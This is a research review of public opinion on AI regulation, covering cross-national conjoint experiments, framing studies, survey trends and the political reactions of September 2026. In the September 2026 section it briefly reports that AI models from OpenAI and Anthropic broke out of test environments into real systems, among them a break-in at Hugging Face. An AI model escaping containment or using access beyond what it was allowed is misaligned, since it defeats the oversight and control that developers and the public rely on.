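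The marginal means understate how often safety proposals beat innovation proposals, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. When both aimed at safety, one won and the other lost, which pulls the average for safety towards 50 percent. If the computer had drawn every feature independently, the aims would have differed in half the pairs, and the safety proposal would have won about 62 percent of those.

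However, the survey software never paired a proposal with an identical one. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals. Of the seven that could appear beside a given proposal, three share its aim and four do not. The aims therefore matched in 3/7 of pairs (43 percent) and differed in 4/7 (57 percent). If *p* is the share of direct contests that safety won, then:

$$0.5625=\tfrac{3}{7}\times 0.5+\tfrac{4}{7}\times p$$

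This gives a *p* of about 0.61. When people had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about three times in five.

Careless answers probably make this preference look weaker than it is, because random clicking pushes every marginal mean towards 50 percent. One attention check required participants to ignore the question's apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39 percent failed. People also chose the first proposal 56 percent of the time, although the order was random. When Lundgren and Tallberg kept only the 8,631 people who had passed the check, most preferences became slightly stronger.

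The preference for safety varied little with what AI was used for. The gap was 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. International rules had their largest lead in warfare, at 5 points, compared with about 2 points in each of the other two areas. If people thought about military AI mainly in terms of national security, we would expect them to favour national control and faster innovation there. People had no clear preference between government and company rules for the workplace, but they preferred government rules for policing and warfare.

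### Large differences between countries

The first three columns of numbers show each gap in percentage points, and a negative number means people preferred the second option. The last column converts the safety gap into the share of direct comparisons in which people preferred safety.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national | Direct contests won by safety |
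|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |

† Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Safety came out ahead in every country, but the Chinese result has a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the Indian preference for safety as modest, but their supplement shows it also falls just short of statistical significance.

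The Chinese estimate is much more precise than the Indian one. China's true gap is probably no larger than 3 points, while India's could be as large as 6. The Indian sample had very few people with little education, so the researchers gave some of them up to 17 times the weight of an average participant. By a standard approximation, the 2,060 weighted Indian participants provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted people would. India also had the highest failure rate on the attention check, at 53 percent. But even if everyone who failed had clicked at random, the gap among the other Indians would be about 6 points, still far below the British one.

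Chinese participants cared much more about who makes the rules than about what the rules aim to do. From the published estimates, we can calculate how often people in each country would choose a proposal over a random alternative. Chinese participants would choose innovation rules from the national government 57 percent of the time and international safety rules from companies 43 percent of the time. The aim mattered most to Americans, who would choose national safety rules from companies 57 percent of the time and national innovation rules from the government 43 percent of the time.

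The usual picture of three models fits the Chinese public fairly well, since people there expect the state to take charge. It fits the American public badly, because Americans were much closer to Germans than to Chinese people on safety and slightly preferred government rules to company rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care less about safety because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. Neither factor is enough by itself. The United States has a leading AI industry and a strong preference for safety, and South Africa and Brazil are in the same World Bank income group as China. Only China and India combine the two factors, and it is easy to construct an explanation from a combination that two of seven countries share once the results are known. The economic-position hypothesis fits the results on international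 rules better, because the two dominant AI powers were the only countries that did not prefer such rules.

Translation might also have affected the results, but Lundgren and Tallberg published the questionnaire only in English, so readers cannot check whether the Chinese version used *anquan*. If it did, the word's broader meaning is unlikely to explain the small gap in China, because it should have made the safety option more attractive there.

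Before the experiment, participants rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was highest in China (5.59), the United Kingdom (5.54) and the United States (5.40), followed by Germany (5.30), Brazil (5.28), South Africa (5.07) and India (4.77). Germans, the only participants under the EU's AI Act, were in the middle. China's first place is weak evidence of stronger support, because Chinese participants also gave higher ratings to all the invented proposals, which Lundgren and Tallberg think reflects how people use rating scales. With age, education, income and attitudes held constant, average Chinese support was about 0.3 points lower than British support.

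### Perceived risk, politics and social position

People who saw AI as a risk or its effects as unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that preferences depend mainly on how people perceive the technology. But they randomly assigned the features of the proposals, not participants' opinions, so they cannot show that perceived risk causes the preference. The comparison also combines all seven countries. Chinese participants were the most optimistic about AI and had almost no preference for safety, which would create some of the link between perceived risk and that preference even if risk perceptions made no difference within any country.

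The same problem affects the comparison of social groups. Among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the safety gap was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these, and the preference for government over companies was 8.6 points larger. Lundgren and Tallberg call this a difference between elites and the rest of the population. But 48 percent of Indian participants and 35 percent of Chinese participants were in the high-income group, compared with about 13 percent in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The "elite" therefore probably includes many Chinese participants, who showed weak support for safety and strong support for government. Comparisons within each country would show how much of the difference reflects social position.

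Political ideology made little difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), based on a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate. Both studies may be right, because they measured politics differently. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about income equality, public ownership and welfare, while the German survey asked how people intended to vote. A party may oppose EU regulation whatever its voters think about incomes.

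### Whether policy is out of step with citizens

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They calculated how often people would choose each of the eight possible proposals. The most popular, international safety rules made by governments, would be chosen about 59 percent of the time. They consider this proposal close to the EU's approach. The least popular, national innovation rules made by companies, would be chosen about 41 percent of the time, and they compare this one to current American policy.

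The claim is strongest for the United States, where the most popular proposal would win 60 percent of the time and the least popular 40 percent. Nearly all of that difference comes from what the rules aim to do. Americans only slightly preferred government rules to company rules and had no clear preference between national and international ones. A national law that put safety first would therefore meet most of the demand that Lundgren and Tallberg found.

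Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that Chinese policy departs from citizens' preferences on the level of regulation is weak, because they compare the policy with the average for all seven countries. Chinese participants preferred national rules, wanted government authority and hardly distinguished between safety and innovation. Their answers are broadly in line with their government's policy, assuming they felt free to give their real opinions.

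Even the least popular proposals were acceptable to many people. On the scale from 1 to 7, the best combination would get an average rating of about 4.8 and the worst about 4.5, both above the neutral 4. Ranking the American approach last therefore does not mean people rejected it. The comparison reduces each country's policy to three labels, which leaves out changes such as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules and the American agreement on outside audits.

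The main weakness is that the proposals did not mention any drawbacks of stricter rules, such as delaying a new medicine, raising prices or helping a rival country. Researchers could measure what people would give up for safety by adding a drawback as a fourth feature. Suppose an extra cost of €100 a year for each household made people 6 points less likely to choose a proposal. If the effect grew in proportion to the cost, the 12.5-point advantage of safety would be worth about €200 a year. Without such a feature, the experiment shows that people prefer safety when everything else is equal, but not that they would accept slower growth to get it.

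Some American polls do mention a drawback of regulation. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if these might give China the lead in AI. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents. This supports Lundgren and Tallberg's view of American opinion, although the possible loss of leadership is an abstract drawback.

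RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, describing the public and policy as "in sync". In its survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. But RAND's questions about leadership did not mention a trade-off either, and Americans can want both the best AI and strict rules for it. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

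A gap between policy and opinion may also have few political consequences if voters care more about other things. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was the main reason for only 1 percent of votes in the American elections of November 2026. Yet when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballots. Those votes had real consequences, unlike survey answers, but they took place only in communities that already had a dispute about data centres, so they are weak evidence of what Americans think about national AI rules.

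### Jobs and an independent authority in 11 countries

People may want different rules once they know how AI would affect employment. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) report a survey of 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. A majority in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain.

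The British were the keenest on an authority in this study and on safety in the seven-country experiment. Only Germans, who are in the EU, came close to feeling as strongly about safety in that experiment, so EU membership does not seem to be the reason. Worry does not explain the ranking either, since Italians were among the people most concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey but among the least likely to want the authority. Many Italians also doubted that their country could regulate AI, so some may expect little from a new public body.

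Sacchi and Buzzelli also looked at how strictly people wanted to regulate AI at work under different assumptions about jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing companies extra profit. It fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the assumptions about jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right.

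The researchers interpret this as concern about how AI's gains and losses are shared. The result on profits only partly fits that interpretation. People wanted the strictest rules when nobody gained, which suggests that they also object to waste. If they cared mainly about fairness, we might expect them to want the strictest rules when companies grew richer by dismissing workers.

The proposals in the seven-country experiment had no stated consequences. The drop in demand when AI creates jobs suggests that people who prefer safety in the abstract may become more lenient if they expect AI to bring work to their town. The 11-country survey cannot show whether this happens everywhere, because it covered only advanced economies and left out China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest. The survey also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, although the article dates the interviews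 to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another.

### Stories about extinction and present harms

Critics of the AI industry often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. If they are right, news about losing control of AI would weaken public demand for the rules that the regulatory frame supports.

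In Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the researchers describe three online experiments on this "distraction hypothesis", all from the first half of 2024:

| | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3,000 | United States |
| Study 2 | 3,000 | Half United States, half United Kingdom |
| Study 3 | 4,800 | United States |

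Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The stories did not weaken people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in Study 1 they strengthened it slightly, by 0.18 points. In every group of Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

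One result did point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The larger Study 3 found no such effect, but it included no British participants, who had made up half of the original sample.

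Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few headlines do not immediately make Americans dismiss present harms. Rating scales may miss some distraction, though, because people can rate every risk highly, while newspapers and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that these findings do not show whether stories about the future affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi's Study 2 also measured support for AI policies, but their article does not report that result, which would have been the most useful one for comparing frames.

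### Messages about competition with China

Politicians in both the United States and China cite international competition to oppose proposals to restrain AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation in Washington and plays a similar role in Beijing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. According to Sacchi and Buzzelli, President Trump rejected new safeguards on the grounds that they would benefit China, while Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to hold China back.

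It is less clear whether such arguments persuade the public. The closest test is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. Americans read one of three short messages or none. The first message was that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second was a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. The third was the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China.

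The message about staying ahead of China had little effect on either answer. Only the warning that quoted Musk made a clear difference, reducing support for military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. Hawking's version warned of the same danger but had no clear effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or the exact wording.

The experiment probably underestimates the effect of the competition frame. Everyone, including the group that read no message, was first told that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. The researchers were therefore comparing people who had read about a race with people who had also read an argument for winning it. They also did not ask about domestic regulation. People who want more military AI may still want strict rules for software used in hiring, and many participants saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation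 with China.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). People who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This makes it plausible that a hopeful message about winning the AI race would also reduce support for regulation, but the environment and rivalry with China are very different subjects.

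None of these message experiments compares cultures. GovAI and Brodeur and colleagues studied only Americans, and Hoes and Gilardi studied only Americans and Britons, who share a language and many news sources. Lundgren and Tallberg covered seven countries but varied the proposals, not the description of AI risk. There appears to be no published experiment that tests how competition or security wording affects support for AI regulation in several countries. Experiments are fairly uncommon in this field, and only 12.4 percent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, or about 31, used a survey experiment.

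A suitable experiment would describe the same AI-assisted attack on a hospital in four ways, one for each frame, and then ask all participants about the same law. Researchers could run it in Germany, China, South Korea and the United States, with a fifth group in each country that read only the facts. If the national-security version raised support for the law in one country and lowered it in another, that would be direct evidence that the frame's effect differs between countries.

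The samples would have to be large. Suppose that 1,000 people in each country read the national-security version, another 1,000 read the bare facts, and about half of each group support the law. The margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points for the frame's effect in one country, and about 6.2 points for the difference between the effects in two countries. If the frame raised support by 5 points in the United States and had no effect in Germany, an experiment of that size could easily miss the difference. With 4,000 people in each group, the margin for the difference would fall to about 3.1 points.

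## Whether public concern, news coverage or government policy moves first

Experiments that measure how people react to a few headlines within minutes cannot show whether years of news coverage make a public more worried about AI, or whether worried voters persuade governments to act. To answer those questions, researchers need dated records of coverage, opinion and policy, preferably from several countries, but such records are scarce. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI provide only a snapshot, and names two recurring American surveys by the polling company YouGov as exceptions.

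### What each direction of influence would look like

In agenda-setting theory, the press influences the public. Voters can also influence governments, and governments can influence the journalists who report on their bills and speeches. An outside event, such as a new product or an attack on a hospital, can affect all of these groups at once.

| Direction | Expected order | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
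| Press to public | Coverage rises, then concern | Concern rises most among people who follow the news |
| Public to government | Concern rises, then rules become stricter | Rules loosen when concern falls |
| Government to press | A bill or speech, then coverage | Journalists adopt officials' terms |
| Event to all three | Everything changes after the event | Several countries react at about the same time |

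With monthly data, researchers can check whether last month's coverage helps to predict this month's concern, after taking last month's concern into account:

$$C_t=a+b\,C_{t-1}+c\,N_{t-1}+e_t$$

Here C is the percentage of people who are concerned, N is the number of articles on AI risk, t is the month, and e is the part of C that the equation doesn't explain. If c is 0.02, then 100 extra articles in one month are associated with concern that is two percentage points higher the next month. The researcher then swaps the two variables to see whether concern also predicts coverage. Economists call this a Granger test.

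The test can mislead because some institutions react faster than others. Suppose an AI-assisted attack closes a hospital on 1 March. Newspapers report it on 2 March, a minister promises a new law on 5 March, and a pollster finds more worry on 20 March. Coverage came before the poll result and would help to predict it, even if most people had heard about the attack from friends. Politicians may also act because they expect voters to become worried. Policy would then move first, even though public opinion was the reason for it.

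### Who wrote about AI risk in Sweden

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) is a study of who led Sweden's national debate on AI before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers searched the debate and opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics divided these among themselves and judged whether each article's main argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk (a concrete problem in the near future) or no risk.

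| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate. Politicians wrote only three of the 42 articles about risk, while academics wrote 22 without co-authors from industry. The paper gives the politicians' overall total as 14 articles, although the figures in its table add up to 12. The number of articles grew sharply from January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, and most of the growth in articles about risk came from articles on short-term problems.

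This shows who wrote the most articles, but it doesn't establish whether public concern, news coverage or government policy moved first. Testing the order would have required comparing the articles' dates with those of parliamentary questions, government proposals or opinion polls. The sudden growth after ChatGPT's launch is also consistent with an outside event prompting everyone to write.

Opinion pages are a poor measure of politicians' attention. A minister can propose a law or call a press conference, while a professor who wants to influence AI policy has few options besides writing for a newspaper. Swedish politicians also had a reason to stay quiet, because the important decisions on AI regulation were being made at EU level. And the sample is small enough for a few people to dominate it. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and none of the computer scientists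 wrote about it.

If the result held up, it would still differ from the earlier pattern in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, which found that Swedish voters followed the opinions of party representatives more than the reverse. They also cite evidence that issues with heavy news coverage came to seem more important to Swedes over time. Neither finding was about AI, but together they suggest that Swedish politicians and newspapers have tended to influence the public more than the public has influenced them.

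Research on other countries suggests that governments and national ambitions can shape coverage too. According to a Canadian study that Bruinsma and colleagues discuss, the mainstream press avoided controversies about AI, partly because promoting the country's AI industry had become a national goal. Another study in their review found that English-language coverage of generative AI surged after technical breakthroughs and during policy debates.

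### The European Commission and the press read in Brussels

The EU began work on AI regulation well before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI, so its policy cannot have started as a response to public alarm about chatbots. The Commission set up a group of AI experts in 2018 and proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before the surge in Swedish articles. Public alarm may still have influenced the final law, since negotiators added rules for general-purpose models that were not in the original proposal.

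If the government moved first, journalists may have adopted its way of describing the issue. In *European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a master's thesis, Tolepbergen (2023) compared 18 European Commission texts with 53 news articles, all from 2018 to 2022. The articles came from outlets that decision-makers in Brussels consider influential, including the *Financial Times*, *Politico*, *The Economist* and Reuters. Tolepbergen looked in each text for Entman's four elements of a frame. A program then grouped the texts that had the most elements in common, and Tolepbergen treated each group as a frame.

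The analysis identified three Commission frames and four media frames. The Commission's arguments for regulation appeared in the press, but journalists did not simply repeat them, and criticism overshadowed them. Influential newspapers therefore seem to have taken the subject from the Commission but not its conclusions. Agenda-setting theory would predict roughly this if the government set the agenda and the press were its audience.

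However, Tolepbergen's thesis assumed that the Commission's framing influenced the media's and did not test this. It compared their content over the whole period, so the results would have looked the same if Commission officials had picked up an argument from the *Financial Times*. Two of the Commission frames rest on only five texts each, so reclassifying one text would lower a frame's share from 28 to 22 percent. The business newspapers and specialist outlets in the thesis are also likely to be more critical of regulation than the papers most Europeans read.

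### American concern and federal policy since 2021

The longest useful series on general concern comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

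| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Federal policy moved in the same direction at first. President Biden issued his order on AI in October 2023, and his administration founded the AI Safety Institute the same year. The government may have been responding to public concern, but it is just as possible that ChatGPT's rapid spread alarmed the public and the White House separately. Annual surveys are too far apart to show which reacted first.

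In the first half of 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and his administration turned the institute towards international competition, but concern stayed between 50 and 52 percent throughout. These small movements mean little, because even two simple random samples as large as Pew Research Center's latest, with 3,488 people, could differ by about 2.3 points through chance alone. The election of a new president explains the policy reversal much better than any change in the average American's opinion.

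Trump may have been responding to his own supporters instead of the average voter. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure was 61 percent among liberals but only 44 percent among conservatives. A Republican president who dismissed the danger would have agreed with most conservatives. But political leaders may also have influenced public opinion. Liberals may have become more worried because a president they disliked was in charge of the technology, and conservatives may have stayed calm because their leaders told them to.

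State policy does not follow average national concern either. Sacchi and Buzzelli point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models in 2024 after large technology companies opposed it. Two years later, he told state authorities to develop new safety proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for such models. National concern barely changed while California moved towards stricter rules and the federal government moved away from them.

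The average has been stable, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. If the same national news had worried everyone, we would expect both groups to move in the same direction, as they did when ChatGPT spread. Jobs are one possible reason for the difference. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69 to 72 percent. Young adults thus became more pessimistic about jobs while their general concern about AI was rising, although the two trends might have a common cause.

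### British opinion since 2023

Britain provides a rough test of whether heavy news coverage changes what people think of first when they think about AI. In late 2023, the government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers again published many warnings about human extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18 percent of Britons polled that week thought first of humanity's survival, while half thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. These figures were essentially the same as in an earlier poll.

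That counts against a strong effect of the press on the public, at least in the short term. But newspapers had carried similar warnings before the summit, so extinction stories may already have had their effect. People can also worry about a danger without it being the first thing they think of. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, although only 29 percent were very concerned.

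British enthusiasm for AI has declined since the summit. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026. The share who said AI products made them excited fell by eight points in one year, to 29 percent, compared with an average of 51 percent across the 32 countries surveyed. Ipsos suggests disappointment as a cause, since only about a third of Britons felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives. If so, personal experience may affect attitudes to AI more than news coverage or government policy does.

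Worry about work has grown faster. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that 54 percent of adults were worried about employment, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier. AI was only part of the reason, since one in eight employers had made redundancies in the past year. A third of adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their jobs at risk. Fear of unemployment predates the recent slowdown, though. In 2023, most people expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, according to YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics*.

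Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, claimed that renaming the AI Security Institute matched public expectations. A June 2026 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) partly supports this, since 63 percent of adults thought AI would increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime. But more people named difficulty recognising fake news or information (81 percent) and the use of personal data without consent (77 percent). The survey came more than a year after the renaming, so it cannot show what Kyle was responding to, but it suggests that a government following public opinion would have given false information and privacy at least as much attention as cybercrime.

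### September 2026

In September 2026, several governments reacted to exactly the same news about AI, which rarely happens. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press).

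Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before Huamani's story appeared. Fortune and other major outlets then carried the story, with Fortune using the headline *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026). Social media attention therefore came before at least some of the news coverage, a sequence missing from the simple model in which the press influences the public. But earlier reports of the summer's break-ins had probably prepared readers to take the warning seriously.

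A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among AI's risks, and argued that commercial competition could make them worse. Sacchi and Buzzelli summarise his plan as outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation.

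Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts calling AI risk a hoax. He asked why AI bosses would want to be regulated, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy. *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* (Walker, 2026) quoted him calling people who warned of harm "treasonous" and "traitors".

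Chinese officials rejected Amodei's proposal as an attempt to contain their country. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported slowing down. In her State of the Union speech that month, she promised to work on AI safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other allies, The News International reported. The best evidence from Britain is about the public rather than ministers. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing after the week's warnings.

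The table sorts these reactions by Entman's four functions. A dash means that the reports cited above mention no such element.

| | Amodei | Trump | Chinese officials | Von der Leyen | British public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI's abilities are growing faster than risk prevention | New safeguards would benefit China | A slowdown would hold back Chinese AI | AI is developing too fast | AI's growing impact |
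| Cause | Commercial competition | A "SICK conspiracy" | American desire for dominance | — | — |
| Blame | The race itself | People who warn of harm | The United States | — | — |
| Remedy | Slower progress, outside evaluators, cooperation | No new safeguards | Reject the proposal | Slower progress, cooperation with allies | — |

Amodei mainly used the technical-security frame. Trump and the Chinese officials used the competition frame, and Trump also used national-security language when he called his opponents traitors. In securitization theory's terms, he treated warnings about AI, rather than AI itself, as the threat.

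Trump thought that restraint would help China, while the Chinese officials thought it would preserve American dominance. Both could be right if they had different kinds of restraint in mind. Limits on American companies alone would help Chinese competitors catch up, but a worldwide slowdown would tend to keep the current leader in front.

### National interest and its limits

These reactions fit the explanation based on economic position quite well. The leaders of the two main AI powers opposed restraint, and the leader of a bloc with few large AI companies supported it. Europe has less to lose from a slowdown and might use the time to catch up.

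However, the precautionary tradition would also have led Europe to react this way, so von der Leyen's speech does not favour either explanation. Giving a speech is also much easier for a government than enforcing a law on its own companies. Her support for slower development was at odds with the EU's own law, since the amendment postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties had taken effect less than two months earlier.

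National interest also cannot explain disagreement within the United States. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei. The most drastic legal proposal came from US Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If the United States simply favoured markets and Europe favoured rules, we would expect the most drastic proposal to come from Brussels.

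Company interests may explain part of this. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow everyone down because competitors would be less likely to overtake it. This does not show that Amodei was insincere, and his plan would have given outsiders access to Anthropic. In November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which moved his remedy closer to the regulatory frame.

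Trump's position changed even faster. On 29 September, 15 days after the hoax posts, he signed the White House accord on voluntary safety commitments. America's economic interests had hardly changed in that time. Public pressure, lobbying by the companies or the approaching November elections could each have played a part, but the dates alone are not enough to tell which did. The accord fit his dislike of binding rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk was a hoax. A researcher who had coded only the hoax posts would have misjudged where policy was heading.

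### What polls showed after the warnings

The day after the signing, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. It also found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed them. Unlike the proposals in the seven-country conjoint experiment, this question included a drawback, though not one that respondents could easily picture affecting them.

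Most Americans wanted more restraint on AI than their president had offered. Thirty percent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Most also did not want to leave the matter to the industry, since 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

The only comparison over time that Quinnipiac University Poll reported is evidence against crediting Coxon and Amodei with these results. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In Britain, 75 percent were concerned about a threat to humanity nine months before the resignation, about as high as the American figure afterwards. Fear of AI was evidently widespread in both countries before September.

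Some opinions may still have changed. Expecting harm in daily life and fearing extinction are different concerns, and a dramatic resignation could increase one without the other. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, reported growing concern. It also found that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

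The Quinnipiac results also show why we can't tell from a high level of concern which framing of AI risk people prefer. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own, even though Coxon and the summer's break-ins had drawn attention to autonomous systems. People worried about human misuse could support better defences against criminals, a harder line against hostile states or stricter duties on companies.

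Pollsters do not appear to have run comparable polls in several countries both before and after September. To measure the effect of such news, they would need to ask the same question in each country at both times and compare the changes. If concern rose from 29 to 35 percent in Germany and from 28 to 30 percent in Japan, for example, the German increase would be four percentage points larger. As in an experiment on frames, detecting a difference that small would require surveying at least 4,000 people in each country each time.

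Researchers can't predict a resignation or a break-in, so they can measure its effect on public concern only if an earlier survey already exists. Pew finished interviewing people in 37 countries in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Repeating its questions in the same countries in early 2027 would give researchers their first broad before-and-after comparison, although the answers would also reflect other changes in people's jobs, their governments and AI between the two surveys.
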